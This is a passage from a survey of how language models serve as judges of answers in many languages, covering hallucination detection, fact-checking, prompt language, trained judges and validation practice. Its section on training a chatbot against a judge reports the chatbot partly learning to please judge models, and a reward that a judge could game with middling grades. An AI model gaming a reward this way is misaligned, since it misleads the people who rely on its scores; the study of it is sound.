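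Chataigner and colleagues' averages by resource level fall more steadily. The researchers had discarded answers that a language detector labelled as in the wrong language. This left few answers in Javanese and Malay, which detectors easily confuse with Indonesian.

A larger study reached a different conclusion. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, examined six families of open models in 30 languages, with 51,133 questions and Wikipedia articles as references. They didn't split answers into claims. They trained Llama 3 8B to mark the tokens of an answer that were hallucinated, and corrected the count for the detector's own errors:

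estimated rate = flagged tokens × precision / (recall × all tokens)

Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flags. If a detector flags 100 of 1,000 tokens with a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.75, the estimated hallucination rate is 100 × 0.60 / (0.75 × 1,000) = 8 percent.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that models produced more hallucinated tokens in high-resource languages because their answers in those languages were longer. After adjusting for length, they found no relation between the hallucination rate and how much text a language has online. Smaller models and models that support more languages hallucinated more.

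The correction depends on good estimates of the detector's precision and recall, which are its weak point. They were measured on answers that GPT-4 wrote in each language and inserted errors into. People marked the errors in only five languages, all high-resource. On these human labels, the detector's F1 was 59 to 73, compared with 70 to 90 on GPT-4's own labels.

The two sets of labels still led to similar estimated rates. For one Llama model in Arabic, the estimate was 9.2 percent with GPT-4's labels and 10.2 percent with human labels. But nobody checked this for the 25 other languages. If the detector misses more real errors in those languages than its results on GPT-4's inserted errors suggest, the estimated rates will be too low and could fail to show a real difference between languages.

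The 2024 and 2025 results therefore don't settle whether models hallucinate more in low-resource languages. The studies also measured different things, the share of unsupported claims and the share of hallucinated tokens. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) makes further tests easier by providing synthetic hallucinations in 215 languages and detectors for 30 European languages. As with other planted errors, synthetic hallucinations may be easier to detect than real ones.

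### Judges without a source

Many developers skip retrieval and rely on the judge's own knowledge. Chikkala, Vykopal and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this choice in *Automatic Fact-checking in English and Telugu*, using 5,006 claims from Indian news and fact-checking sites. Native speakers corrected the Telugu translations, so the content was the same in both languages. The table shows F1 for labelling claims as true or false.

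| Model | Evidence | English | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | None | 80.2 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | Documents found by a basic retrieval system | 58.2 | 40.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | Text from web pages linked to the claim | 86.1 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Documents found by a basic retrieval system | 57.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Text from web pages linked to the claim | 77.2 | 80.6 |

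When given the right text, Llama 3 70B did almost as well in Telugu as in English, so its poor result without evidence cannot come only from being unable to read Telugu. It may not have known the facts, or may have failed to recall them when the claim was in Telugu. The newer Llama 3.3 had a much smaller gap between the two languages, even without evidence.

The basic system asked a small model, Command R7B, to provide supporting documents. Its retrieval was poor, and both models had a lower F1 with it than with no retrieval, in both languages. The results with linked pages may be too optimistic because nearly all the false claims came from fact-checking sites, whose pages often state the verdict.

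Local facts are especially hard for judge models to grade. Whitehouse and colleagues gave their judges no source for grading local factual accuracy, and an untrained Qwen3-4B reached a macro-F1 of only 22.5 on it, compared with 43.1 on tone. In the MENLO ratings, local factual accuracy also covers whether an answer is complete. Macro-F1 averages the F1 values of the five grades, so rare grades count as much as common ones.

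Training on human ratings raised macro-F1 by up to 5.7 points on other qualities but by at most 0.6 on local factual accuracy, where training on all four qualities together lowered it. A few thousand ratings cannot teach a judge the customs and institutions of 47 places, though they can teach it how people use a scale. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest giving judges a search tool. The rubric may also be part of the difficulty, because an answer with no false statements could still get a low grade for leaving something out.

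Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, argue that models store more factual knowledge than their direct answers show. They compared 18 ways of checking a claim without a source. Methods that used a model's internal activity often did better than those that used only its output probabilities. Skipping retrieval could speed up checking, but no method without retrieval can confirm a local fact that the model never learned.

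### The language of the question, the answer and the instructions

A developer using a judge model to check Hindi answers can write its instructions in English or Hindi. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) separately varied the language of the question, the language requested for the answer, and the language of the instruction to judge it. They tested ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of 960 questions, using English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi.

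Each model judged its own answers. The researchers gave it the question, its answer and an instruction to say whether the answer was true. They used the probability it gave to "True" over "False" as its confidence. The answer stayed the same while the instruction changed language, so any change in confidence came from the instruction.

On average, the language of the instruction had little effect on how reliable the models' confidence was. Yeom and colleagues measured the probability that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, and it changed by at most 0.02 between instruction languages. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy. If a model is 90 percent confident about a group of answers but only 60 percent are right, the gap is 0.30. This error changed by up to 0.04, and was lowest with French instructions and highest with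 Korean or Chinese ones. It averaged 0.27 to 0.37, so choosing the best language would not have made the models well calibrated.

However, the language of the instructions can completely change a single verdict. One correct French answer got a confidence of 1.00 with English or French instructions and less than 0.001 with Chinese or Hindi ones. On the two question sets with free-text answers, confidence separated right from wrong answers slightly better when the answer and the instructions were in the same language.

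The study also shows how a poor judge can hide a difference between languages. Yeom and colleagues first gave M-Prometheus-14B the reference answers and had it decide which answers were correct. It accepted 66.0 percent of a sample of answers to multiple-choice exam questions, while human reviewers accepted 37.9 percent. About half of this gap arose because reviewers also rejected answers that chose the right option but explained it wrongly. But the judge also accepted 55 answers that, according to the reviewer, chose the wrong option.

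When Yeom and colleagues compared the chosen letter with the answer key instead, accuracy was 19.8 percentage points higher for English questions than for Hindi ones. The gap was only 3.8 points in the judge's scores. The true effect of language is probably somewhat below 19.8 points, because reviewers found serious translation defects in up to 10 of 24 Hindi questions.

On the free-text questions, the judge erred in the other direction. In one of the two sets, it accepted about as many English and Korean answers as the reviewers did, but 14 percentage points fewer Hindi ones. This figure is rough because there were only about 50 answers per language, but it still shows that a reference answer in the prompt does not make the judge equally strict in every language.

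### Checking an answer against supplied documents

Some chatbots receive documents with each question and should answer only from these. The judge must then decide whether the answer is faithful to the documents, which is easier than deciding whether it is true. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) tested judges on this task with Romanian administrative documents labelled by native speakers. They compared grading the answer directly, ranking answers, and breaking answers into small statements.

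Breaking answers down worked best for judging faithfulness, where Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people 96 percent of the time. Ranking worked best for judging whether answers addressed the question, with 90 percent agreement. Smaller models did worse. The faithfulness figure is encouraging, but much of it could be chance agreement if most answers were faithful. It also covers only one type of text in one language, Romanian, which has far more text available than Swahili.

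The amount of text the judge receives also matters. *SEEK* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) trained models to label claims from fact-checking sites in 25 languages. On languages and sites it had seen in training, a Llama model's macro-F1 rose from 0.40 with short excerpts from search results to 0.67 with longer passages chosen from the full pages. In languages it had not been trained on, the score rose only from 0.22 to 0.30. The full pages often include the fact-checkers' verdict, so part of the gain may come from reading the verdict rather than weighing the evidence.

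Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, removed sentences that gave away the verdict and then damaged the evidence on purpose. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B checked 190 claims in each of four languages. With undamaged evidence, their published accuracy was:

| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0% | 58.4% |
| German | 70.5% | 63.7% |
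| Greek | 24.7% | 46.8% |
| Greek, translated into English | 64.2% | 51.1% |
| Romanian | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| Romanian, translated into English | 50.5% | 42.6% |

Translating the claims helped a lot, especially for Llama. But these figures may measure how readily a model answers "refuted" more than how well it checks facts. None of the claims were true, most were labelled "refuted", and Shah counted only that verdict as correct. A model that always answered "refuted" would score 100 percent on the claims with that label. Shah reports scoring only those claims, but the percentages fit a total of 190, which is all the claims. Llama's 70.5 percent in German equals 134 of 190 claims, more than the 109 German claims labelled "refuted".

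The damage took four forms: deleting random sentences, deleting the most relevant ones, replacing sentences with unrelated text, and changing details in the most relevant sentences. Changing details did the most harm. When Shah altered 70 percent of the affected sentences, Llama's accuracy in English fell from 80.0 to 16.8 percent. A checker that treats its source as correct will repeat the source's errors, so a single wrong passage about Kilimanjaro could make it reject the answer "Tanzania".

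DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1 judged the written explanations. DeepSeek R1's average score for Llama in English fell only from 19 to 15.5 out of 25, and Shah suggests that such judges may underestimate the damage. A simpler explanation for the small drop is the rubric. Three of its five criteria cover political, sociocultural and linguistic bias, and changing details in the evidence need not affect those scores. The other two cover logic and use of the evidence, and a model that reasons well from a falsified document can deserve high marks for both.

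Human grades support this reading. Shah graded 60 explanations, 15 in each language, before seeing the judges' scores. For English, Shah's average grade fell by 4.4 points with the altered evidence, compared with 3.5 for DeepSeek R1 and 4.1 for GPT-4.1 on the same sample. One person's grades for 15 claims per language are limited evidence, but they suggest that the judges mostly followed the rubric. A developer who wants to know whether an answer is true also has to check whether the documents are accurate.

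## Attempts to make judges more reliable

A developer whose judge model grades answers poorly can reword its prompt, change the material provided with each answer, train it on graded examples or combine it with other judges. Rewording the prompt takes the least work, but most advice on how to do it comes from tests in English.

### Nine prompts and four judges

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) tested this advice in 27 languages, 20 of them from sub-Saharan Africa. Four open judge models (Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 2.5 72B) graded translations, summaries, answers to questions and mathematics solutions from 1 to 5. The simplest of the nine prompts contained only the task, the rubric and the text. Others added graded examples, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or told the judge that it was a professional translator.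 The judges returned 1.07 million valid grades.

To compare the influence of the judge with that of the prompt, the researchers calculated

η² = variation in grades associated with one factor / total variation in grades

| Factor | All tasks | Translations | Summaries | Questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 8.7% | 0.6% | 43.8% | 25.1% | 22.2% |
| Prompt | 1.2% | 0.7% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
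| Combination of the two | 5.6% | 1.7% | 16.5% | 24.7% | 29.7% |

Across all tasks, the choice of judge mattered about seven times as much as the choice of prompt. The last row measures how much a prompt's effect depends on the judge. If a prompt raised one judge's grades by half a point and lowered another's by half a point, the prompt's own share would be zero and the whole effect would appear in the last row. A prompt that works well with one judge may therefore not help another, or may make its grades worse.

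Gemma's unusually low grades with the plain prompt probably account for part of the last row. With that prompt, it gave correct answers to questions an average grade of only 2.29. With the other prompts, its grades were in the same range as those of the other judges.

These shares measure how much the grades changed, not whether they improved. Apart from one set of machine translations, the judges graded human-written reference texts, most of which deserve a 5. Average grades for questions and for most translations were above 4.5, which left little room for prompts to differ. A prompt that made a judge give everything a 5 would look ideal in this test. Step-by-step reasoning produced the most even grades across languages, but also the highest average grades on every task where the researchers tried it, so the grades may be even because they are crowded at the top of the scale. The published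 translation prompts also include the reference translation, so a judge may sometimes have been comparing a text with itself.

The judges used more of the scale when the texts had real faults. On translations and summaries by actual models, Qwen 2.5 32B's average grade fell from 4.42 to 3.35, and the standard deviation rose from 0.61 to 1.03. This check covered only some of the judges and prompts.

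### Instructions in the language of the answer

Translating the instructions and rubric into the language of the text raised the average grade Gemma gave by 0.83 points and lowered Aya's by 0.32, although both judges graded identical texts. The two Qwen judges' averages fell by 0.20 and 0.10. Aya's grades fell by 2.16 points for Yoruba texts and 1.20 for Swahili, but rose by 0.22 for Spanish.

Gemma gave unusually low grades with the plain prompt, so although its rise looks like an improvement, since good texts deserve high grades, it started from a low level. Native speakers had checked the prompts in only some of the languages, so poor translations may explain part of Aya's losses. They cannot explain all of them, since Aya also lost 1.19 points in Persian, where the prompt had been checked. The published Catalan prompt, unlike the plain English one, calls the judge an expert and does not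 ask for a separate grade on each criterion, so some of the change may come from the wording rather than the language.

Comparing judges' scores with human grades is more informative. The table shows the rank correlation between the two on about 12,600 machine translations in 11 African languages.

| Prompt | Aya | Gemma | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, judge described as a professional translator | 0.404 | 0.423 | 0.415 | 0.366 |
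| English, with a reminder not to penalise other languages | 0.326 | 0.406 | 0.398 | 0.335 |
| Instructions in the target language | 0.219 | 0.455 | 0.414 | 0.356 |
| Judge translates the text into English first | 0.244 | 0.331 | 0.266 | 0.250 |

Instructions in the target language gave Gemma its best result in the table and Aya its worst. The Qwen judges performed almost the same with these instructions as with the professional role. A developer can start with English instructions and a specific role, but would need to test translated instructions on the actual judge to find out whether they work better.

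English instructions also worked well in a study of trained judges for Spanish and Basque. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) either translated the whole training set or translated only the questions and answers and left the rubrics in English. When grading with English rubrics, judges trained with English rubrics had a correlation of 0.73 with the correct grades, compared with 0.56 for those trained with translated rubrics. This advantage disappeared on a second test set with a different kind of data.

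### Translating the answer before judging

Mehrabi and colleagues compared the grades from different prompts with human grades and found that translating the text into English before grading gave the lowest average agreement. One likely reason is that translation removes evidence of errors. The correct "mlima mrefu" and the ungrammatical "mlima kirefu" both become "tall mountain", so a judge that relies on the English version cannot deduct points for the error. It would also miss the English sentence in the Kilimanjaro reply, because translation leaves that sentence unchanged.

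The judge in this study also had to translate the text itself, within the same prompt, so a judge that read Yoruba poorly would translate it poorly. A separate translation system might preserve the meaning better, but it would still lose the grammar of the original. Translation is much less harmful when the judge is only checking facts, as Shafayat and colleagues found with biographies.

### Two answers side by side

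Whether the judge is shown one answer or two can matter more than the wording of the prompt. Whitehouse and colleagues had eight judges grade the answers in their MENLO dataset both ways. Judges shown two answers still graded each one and did not have to name a winner. The table shows how often the two grades led to the same result as the human grades.

| Judge | One answer at a time | One at a time, with three graded examples | Two answers side by side |
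|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 41.7% | 44.0% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 42.2% | 42.9% | 59.1% |
| o3 | 45.1% | 44.7% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o | 42.9% | 45.9% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.5% | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42.2% | 41.2% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4% | 38.6% | 55.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.9% | 37.2% | 50.5% |

Showing the judge both answers together produced a gain of 10 to 18 percentage points, far more than graded examples did. Ties may explain part of the gain, because a judge that gives most answers a 4 will often give both answers a 4 when it sees them separately, and a tie counts as wrong whenever people preferred one answer. But the grades also moved closer to the human ones, with macro-F1 over the five grades rising by 6 to 12 points.

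The drawback is that a grade now depends on the other answer. A mediocre Swahili reply might get a 4 next to a bad one and a 3 next to a good one, so a developer who wants to compare grades over time would have to use the same comparison answers every time. Another reason for care is that Tripathi and colleagues found that irrelevant style sways pairwise preferences more than separate scores, although their judges had to choose a winner.

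Detailed rubrics helped mainly when the judge saw one answer. Compared with a prompt that only named the five grades, they raised macro-F1 by an average of 4.3 points and correct results by 2.5 points. With two answers, both gains were only about one point, possibly because a second answer, like a rubric, already gives the judge something to compare against. GPT-4.1 benefited most. Its macro-F1 rose from 22.3 to 32.2 when it graded single answers.

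### Rewarding a judge for matching people

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained two judges, Qwen3-4B and Llama 4 Scout, on about 4,400 pairs of answers with human grades. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out many responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The judge reasoned in writing, graded both answers, and received the reward

R = points for grade A + points for grade B + order bonus − penalties

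Each grade earns 1 point if it matches the human grade exactly and half a point if it is one step away. The order bonus is 1 point if the judge's grades put the answers in the same order as people did, or tie them when people did. A missing or invalid grade costs 1 point, and a mistake in the output format costs 0.2. If people gave the two answers a 4 and a 2, the possible rewards include:

| Judge's grades | Points for grades | Order bonus | Total |
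|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 5 and 3 | 0.5 + 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.5 + 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 and 4 | 0 + 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

The third row shows that when near misses are rewarded by themselves, a judge can collect half points by giving everything a middling grade. This probably explains the results Whitehouse and colleagues got when they trained Qwen3-4B with different parts of the reward. With points for exact grades only, 58.3 percent of its results were correct. Adding the half points lowered this to 51.5 percent, but adding the order bonus as well raised it to 60.0 percent and gave the best macro-F1.

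Training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 57.1 to 60.0 percent and Llama 4 Scout's from 56.3 to 62.6 percent. The untrained GPT-4.1 reached 59.2 percent. With 1,766 test pairs, the margin of error is about two points either way, so only the trained Scout was plausibly better than GPT-4.1. Training the judges to output grades directly, without reasoning, also raised Scout's accuracy, to 60.1 percent, but lowered Qwen3-4B's to 53.7 percent.

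The gains were uneven across languages. Qwen3-4B improved by 18 points in Romanian but lost 15.4 points in European Spanish. Each variety had fewer than 40 test pairs, so that loss amounts to only about six pairs.

When Whitehouse and colleagues tested a judge on all 47 varieties, it did worse after training on the English pairs alone than with no training. This suggests that a judge cannot learn to grade Thai or Swahili from English examples, though a lack of data may also have contributed. The dataset has only about a hundred training pairs per variety, so the English set was much smaller than the full set.

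### Hercule and M-Prometheus

Human grades are expensive, so other projects trained judges on text and grades produced by language models. In *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) built Hercule, a set of six judges based on Llama 3.1 8B, one each for Bengali, French, German, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu. They started from 100,000 English examples, each with a question, an answer, a rubric, a reference answer and a grade. GPT-4o translated the questions and answers, while the rubrics and reference answers stayed in English. A developer can therefore grade a Telugu answer without a Telugu reference answer.

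Hercule had an average weighted kappa of 0.73 on RECON, the test set released with it, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4o. Weighted kappa penalizes large differences between grades more than small ones. A version of Hercule without a reference answer had a kappa 0.06 to 0.09 lower in every language. A French reference worked about as well as an English one, with a kappa of 0.73 compared with 0.75.

But RECON favours Hercule, because GPT-4o wrote RECON's answers to deserve particular grades and Hercule's training examples were made in a very similar way. Hercule's lead was smaller on a set of 100 answers per language that ordinary models wrote and native speakers graded. The correlation between its grades and theirs averaged 0.62 across Bengali, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu, compared with 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 405B. In Hindi, GPT-4o did better, at 0.61 to Hercule's 0.53.

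Training only on English also failed here. The same base model, trained on the original English examples, had a kappa of only 0.08 in Hindi and 0.39 in Urdu. A judge trained on German reached 0.70 in Hindi, though its judge training included no Hindi examples. It may have learned to compare an answer in one language with a rubric and reference in another, which English examples cannot teach.

In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write new questions and answers of varying quality directly in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi, instead of using translated examples. They call this data "natively multilingual", but no native speaker wrote it. They added 80,000 graded translations and trained Qwen 2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, which can grade single answers or compare two.

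| Judge | MM-Eval | M-RewardBench | RewardBench (English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B, before training | 68.2% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 77.3% | 79.5% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4o | 71.9% | 85.8% | 86.0% |

M-Prometheus gained nine points on MM-Eval, where most of the pairs are not translations, but scored slightly lower on the other two tests. It improved most on safety, linguistics and language mixing, while the untrained model was better at ordinary chat.

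Pombal and colleagues also trained smaller variants to test which changes mattered. Starting from Qwen 2.5 7B instead of Mistral 7B raised accuracy by 10 to 14 points on the two multilingual tests, far more than any choice of training data. Adding translated examples in three languages lowered MM-Eval accuracy from 64.6 to 62.8 percent, while adding Claude's examples barely changed it (64.8 percent). This is modest evidence against translated data, because the answers in the two sets were also written by different models. Adding graded translations raised accuracy to 67.5 percent, mostly because the judge became better at detecting mixed languages. This may be the most useful change for developers who care about language fidelity.

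### When the test differs from the training data

Neither project shows whether a trained judge has learned to grade or only to recognise one kind of example. Zubiaga and colleagues tested this with two datasets, RECON, which resembles their training examples, and FLASK, which differs because it is an older English set in which people graded real answers by language models. They translated both sets into Spanish and Basque and trained judges based on Llama 3.1 models, including Latxa, a version already adapted to Basque. The table shows the judges' correlations with the correct grades.

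| Judge | RECON, Spanish | RECON, Basque | FLASK, Spanish | FLASK, Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa 8B | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Latxa 8B, trained | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Latxa 70B | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Latxa 70B, trained | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| M-Prometheus | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

The small trained judge matched the untrained 70B model on RECON, and also GPT-5.2 in Basque, but it was far behind both models on FLASK. Training the 70B model made it worse on FLASK in both languages and in English. Another table in the paper gives somewhat different RECON figures for the same judges, including 0.82 instead of 0.72 for the small trained judge in Spanish, but these discrepancies are much smaller than the contrast between the two test sets.

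With each round of training, the 70B judge gave more answers a 5. Its grades for conciseness and readability moved slightly closer to human grades, but its grades for logical correctness and factuality moved further away. Training a judge to assess style could therefore make it worse at judging facts.

A judge model's knowledge of the language it is judging seems to matter more than the language of its training examples. Latxa 8B trained on English examples reached 0.76 on the Basque version of RECON, while an ordinary Llama trained on Basque translations reached 0.72. Training on all three languages gave even better results for Basque, but used three times as many examples.

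### Majority votes and small scorers

Combining judges requires no training. After finding low agreement between verdicts on the same content in different languages, Fu and Liu took the majority verdict of Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B. On reading questions, the majority verdict had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.32 across languages, compared with 0.07 for the least consistent judge.

Comparing the vote with the worst judge sets a low standard. Qwen alone reached a consistency of 0.36 on the same questions, and the vote was more consistent than the best of the three judges in only two of ten tests. Averaged over the five tasks, the vote scored 0.29 for correct/incorrect verdicts and 0.20 for grades, while Qwen scored 0.27 and 0.21. Voting protects a developer who does not know which judge is poor, but it requires running three judges instead of one. It cannot correct an error that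 most of the judges share, such as missing the same grammatical mistake in Telugu. Fu and Liu measured only the consistency of the vote, not its accuracy.

In *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge with much smaller models that return only numbers and always give the same text the same score. They trained these models on about 540,000 texts graded by GPT-4.1. On 8,617 texts graded by people in six languages, the best model's scores differed from the human grades by an average of 0.78 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.92 for Gemini 3 Flash, although Gemini did better in Arabic. The human grades averaged 4.33, so a program that gave every text about 4.3 might also have a small average error. Alam and colleagues warn that their models probably share GPT-4.1's stylistic preferences and mistakes.

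### Removing the signs of translation

Zhang and colleagues also designed a training method against translationese bias. It targets the two signs they had linked to the bias, closeness to English and predictability. The method, DIBJudge, splits the model's internal representation of each text into two parts. The judge bases its verdict on one part only, and the other part serves as a place to put the two signs. Training minimises the sum

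L = L_task + β L_compress + γ L_bias + λ L_separate

L_task is the error in the verdicts. L_compress penalises the first part for carrying more information than the verdict needs. L_bias is low when the second part captures the two signs well, and L_separate penalises any correlation between the two parts. The weights β, γ and λ set the balance between these terms. After training, the judge no longer needs the second part.

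Compared with ordinary training, the method reduced the bias by an average of 80 percent on reading passages, 75 percent on news summaries and 56 percent on open-ended answers. Accuracy also rose. The 8-billion-parameter DIBJudge scored 91.4 percent on M-RewardBench and 87.5 percent on MM-Eval, compared with 88.6 and 85.3 percent for mR3-Qwen3-8B, which has the same base model and training data. The correlation between an answer's length and its grade also fell from 0.55 to 0.31, although the method does not target length.

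Some of the drop in bias may come from better error detection, because the harder tests also contain planted errors. The higher accuracy on other benchmarks suggests that this happened to some extent. A judge that ignores predictability might also become worse at grading fluency, because clumsy or ungrammatical text is often less predictable than good text. Only a comparison with native speakers' fluency grades could rule that out.

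### Training a chatbot to please the judge

A judge can also serve as a reward model, which means its grades are used to train a chatbot. Whitehouse and colleagues used their trained Qwen3-4B judge to improve the original Qwen3-4B. The model wrote eight answers to each of 3,000 prompts, the judge graded them in pairs, and each answer's average grade became its reward. The prompts tested fluency, tone and localised tone. The researchers left out local factual accuracy because the judge was too weak at grading it.

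Other judge models then graded answers from the original and improved models, and people also graded answers in ten language varieties. All ten, which include Arabic, Hindi, Thai and Vietnamese, have relatively large amounts of text available.

| Graded by | Language varieties | Original model | Improved model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47 | 3.21 | 4.37 | 1.16 |
| Qwen3-32B | 47 | 3.44 | 4.29 | 0.85 |
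| Llama 4 Scout, trained as a judge | 47 | 3.01 | 3.79 | 0.78 |
| Llama 4 Scout, trained as a judge | 10 | 3.36 | 4.22 | 0.86 |
| People | 10 | 3.31 | 3.67 | 0.36 |

People preferred the new answer in 55.7 percent of pairs and the old one in 35.2 percent, so the improvement was real. But the trained Scout judge chose the old answer in only 9.6 percent of pairs, and its choices showed more than twice the gain that people's did.

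The most likely reason for this gap is that the chatbot had partly learned to produce answers that judge models score highly. General leniency by Scout cannot explain it, because Scout's average for the original model (3.36) was almost the same as the human average (3.31), and the two diverged only on the model trained against a judge. Random disagreement among the human raters is not a good explanation either, because it would largely average out.

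Training can amplify a judge's stylistic bias even if the judge is usually right. Suppose two of the eight answers to a Swahili prompt are equally good, but the judge overrates one because it is more effusive. Training reinforces that answer, and over thousands of prompts the judge's small errors add up to a style. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect something similar, a "stylistic caricature" of native-like writing. Their examples of judges giving higher fluency grades to more emotional text fit this explanation, as does the judges' scores rising most for tone.

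The chatbot's scores rose most when GPT-4.1 was the judge. GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, so the chatbot did not just exploit a quirk of the judge that trained it. The judges seem to share some preferences that people do not, so using a different judge for the final evaluation is not enough to guard against them. Nobody checked the gain against human judgments in the other 37 language varieties, which include Swahili and Bengali.

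The same problem affects Pombal and colleagues' test of M-Prometheus's practical value. The 7-billion-parameter version picked the best of 30 answers by a small Qwen model in French, Chinese and Hindi, and its picks had an expected win rate of 66 percent against the small model's usual answers. The rate was 56 percent when Qwen 2.5 7B, without training as a judge, did the picking. But Llama 3.3 70B, not people, decided which answers were better, so part of the difference may arise because M-Prometheus and Llama favor the same kinds of answers.

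## How published evaluations validate their judges, and how to validate one

Most developers will use an existing model as a judge rather than train their own, and will want to know whether it can grade answers in their language. They often cannot find this out from published evaluations, because many researchers and companies never checked their judge in every language they used it for.

### What 33 papers checked

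In *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Doğruöz and colleagues searched the November 2025 version of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics papers. They found 650 papers whose titles or abstracts contained terms for both language models and judging. Only 49 of these also contained "multilingual", "low-resource" or a similar term, and 33 of those 49 used a language model to grade text.

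Of the 33 papers, 26 used GPT models as judges, and ten of those used no other judge. Fifteen papers relied on a single model family. Only three used open models alone. Many of the results are therefore hard to reuse, because a company can change or withdraw a closed model.

Twenty-three papers (70 percent) compared the judge's verdicts with human judgments or reference labels in at least one language. The counts in the table come from Doğruöz and colleagues' notes on each paper. They define low-resource languages as those in classes 0 to 3 on Joshi and colleagues' scale.

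| How the researchers checked the judge | All papers | Papers with a low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| Against people or reference labels, in every language | 15 | 10 |
| Against people or reference labels, in some languages | 3 | 3 |
| Against people or reference labels, in English only | 2 | 0 |
| Against people or reference labels, languages not stated | 3 | 2 |
| For consistency only | 2 | 1 |
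| No direct check | 8 | 3 |

Doğruöz and colleagues' notes include only two papers in which researchers validated judges in English alone, so the notes don't support their conclusion that this is still the usual practice. But in nine of the 19 papers with a low-resource language, researchers either left some languages unchecked or didn't say which ones they had checked.

Two papers checked their judges only in English. In one of them, Mendonca and colleagues (2024) built a judge for the coherence of dialogues in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, and compared it with human ratings from an existing English dataset. Among the papers that did not check their judges, Thakur and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o compare answers in 18 languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Yoruba, and treated its preferences as correct. Duwal and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali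 text and justified this by citing its general multilingual ability.

Checking a judge in the language being evaluated can also show that it judges poorly. Sitaram and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's ratings of summaries with people's ratings in some of the study's 37 languages. The kappa for overall quality was 0.03, barely better than chance. Sato and colleagues (2024) found correlations of 0.27 to 0.52 between GPT-4o mini's and people's ratings of translations into four Indian languages. Both papers count towards the 70 percent.

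Low-resource languages made up at least half of the languages in only eight papers, six of which dealt mainly with South Asia. Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba were the only sub-Saharan African languages in the set, and no paper covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language. The classes are also rough, since the review lists Slovene in class 0 for one paper and class 3 for another.

The search covered one archive and matched only titles and abstracts, so it would miss a paper on Swahili whose abstract contains neither "multilingual" nor "low-resource". It would also miss papers that use a judge as a routine tool without mentioning it in the abstract. Researchers who use a judge this way may be less likely to validate it, in which case 70 percent is too high an estimate for the field.

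Doğruöz and colleagues recommend that researchers validate the judge in each language and have people grade at least a small part of the data. They also recommend checking whether a simpler measure would work as well, and keeping scores such as chrF alongside the judge when reference texts exist, because these can reveal an answer in the wrong language variety. They recommend testing cultural and specialist knowledge separately from language skill. In an accompanying checklist, they ask authors to state which languages they did not validate, give confidence estimates for each language, and describe how they chose their human graders.

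### What companies and governments publish

Developers' own reports can also leave open how well a model writes in languages other than English. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, warns that "Output quality varies by language." Its section on multilingual performance covers two benchmarks: GMMLU, a multilingual set of exam questions, and MILU, which covers 11 Indic languages and 41 subjects, according to IBM's *Can your AI reason across the Indic language spectrum?*. Both are multiple-choice, so a program can mark them without a judge. The scores don't measure how well a model writes in Hindi, for example, because it only has to pick the right option.

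OpenAI uses a judge model to grade open-ended answers in IndQA, a benchmark of 2,278 questions about Indian culture in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. According to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025), 261 experts wrote the questions, along with an ideal answer and a list of weighted criteria for each. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the answer's score is the share of possible points it earns.

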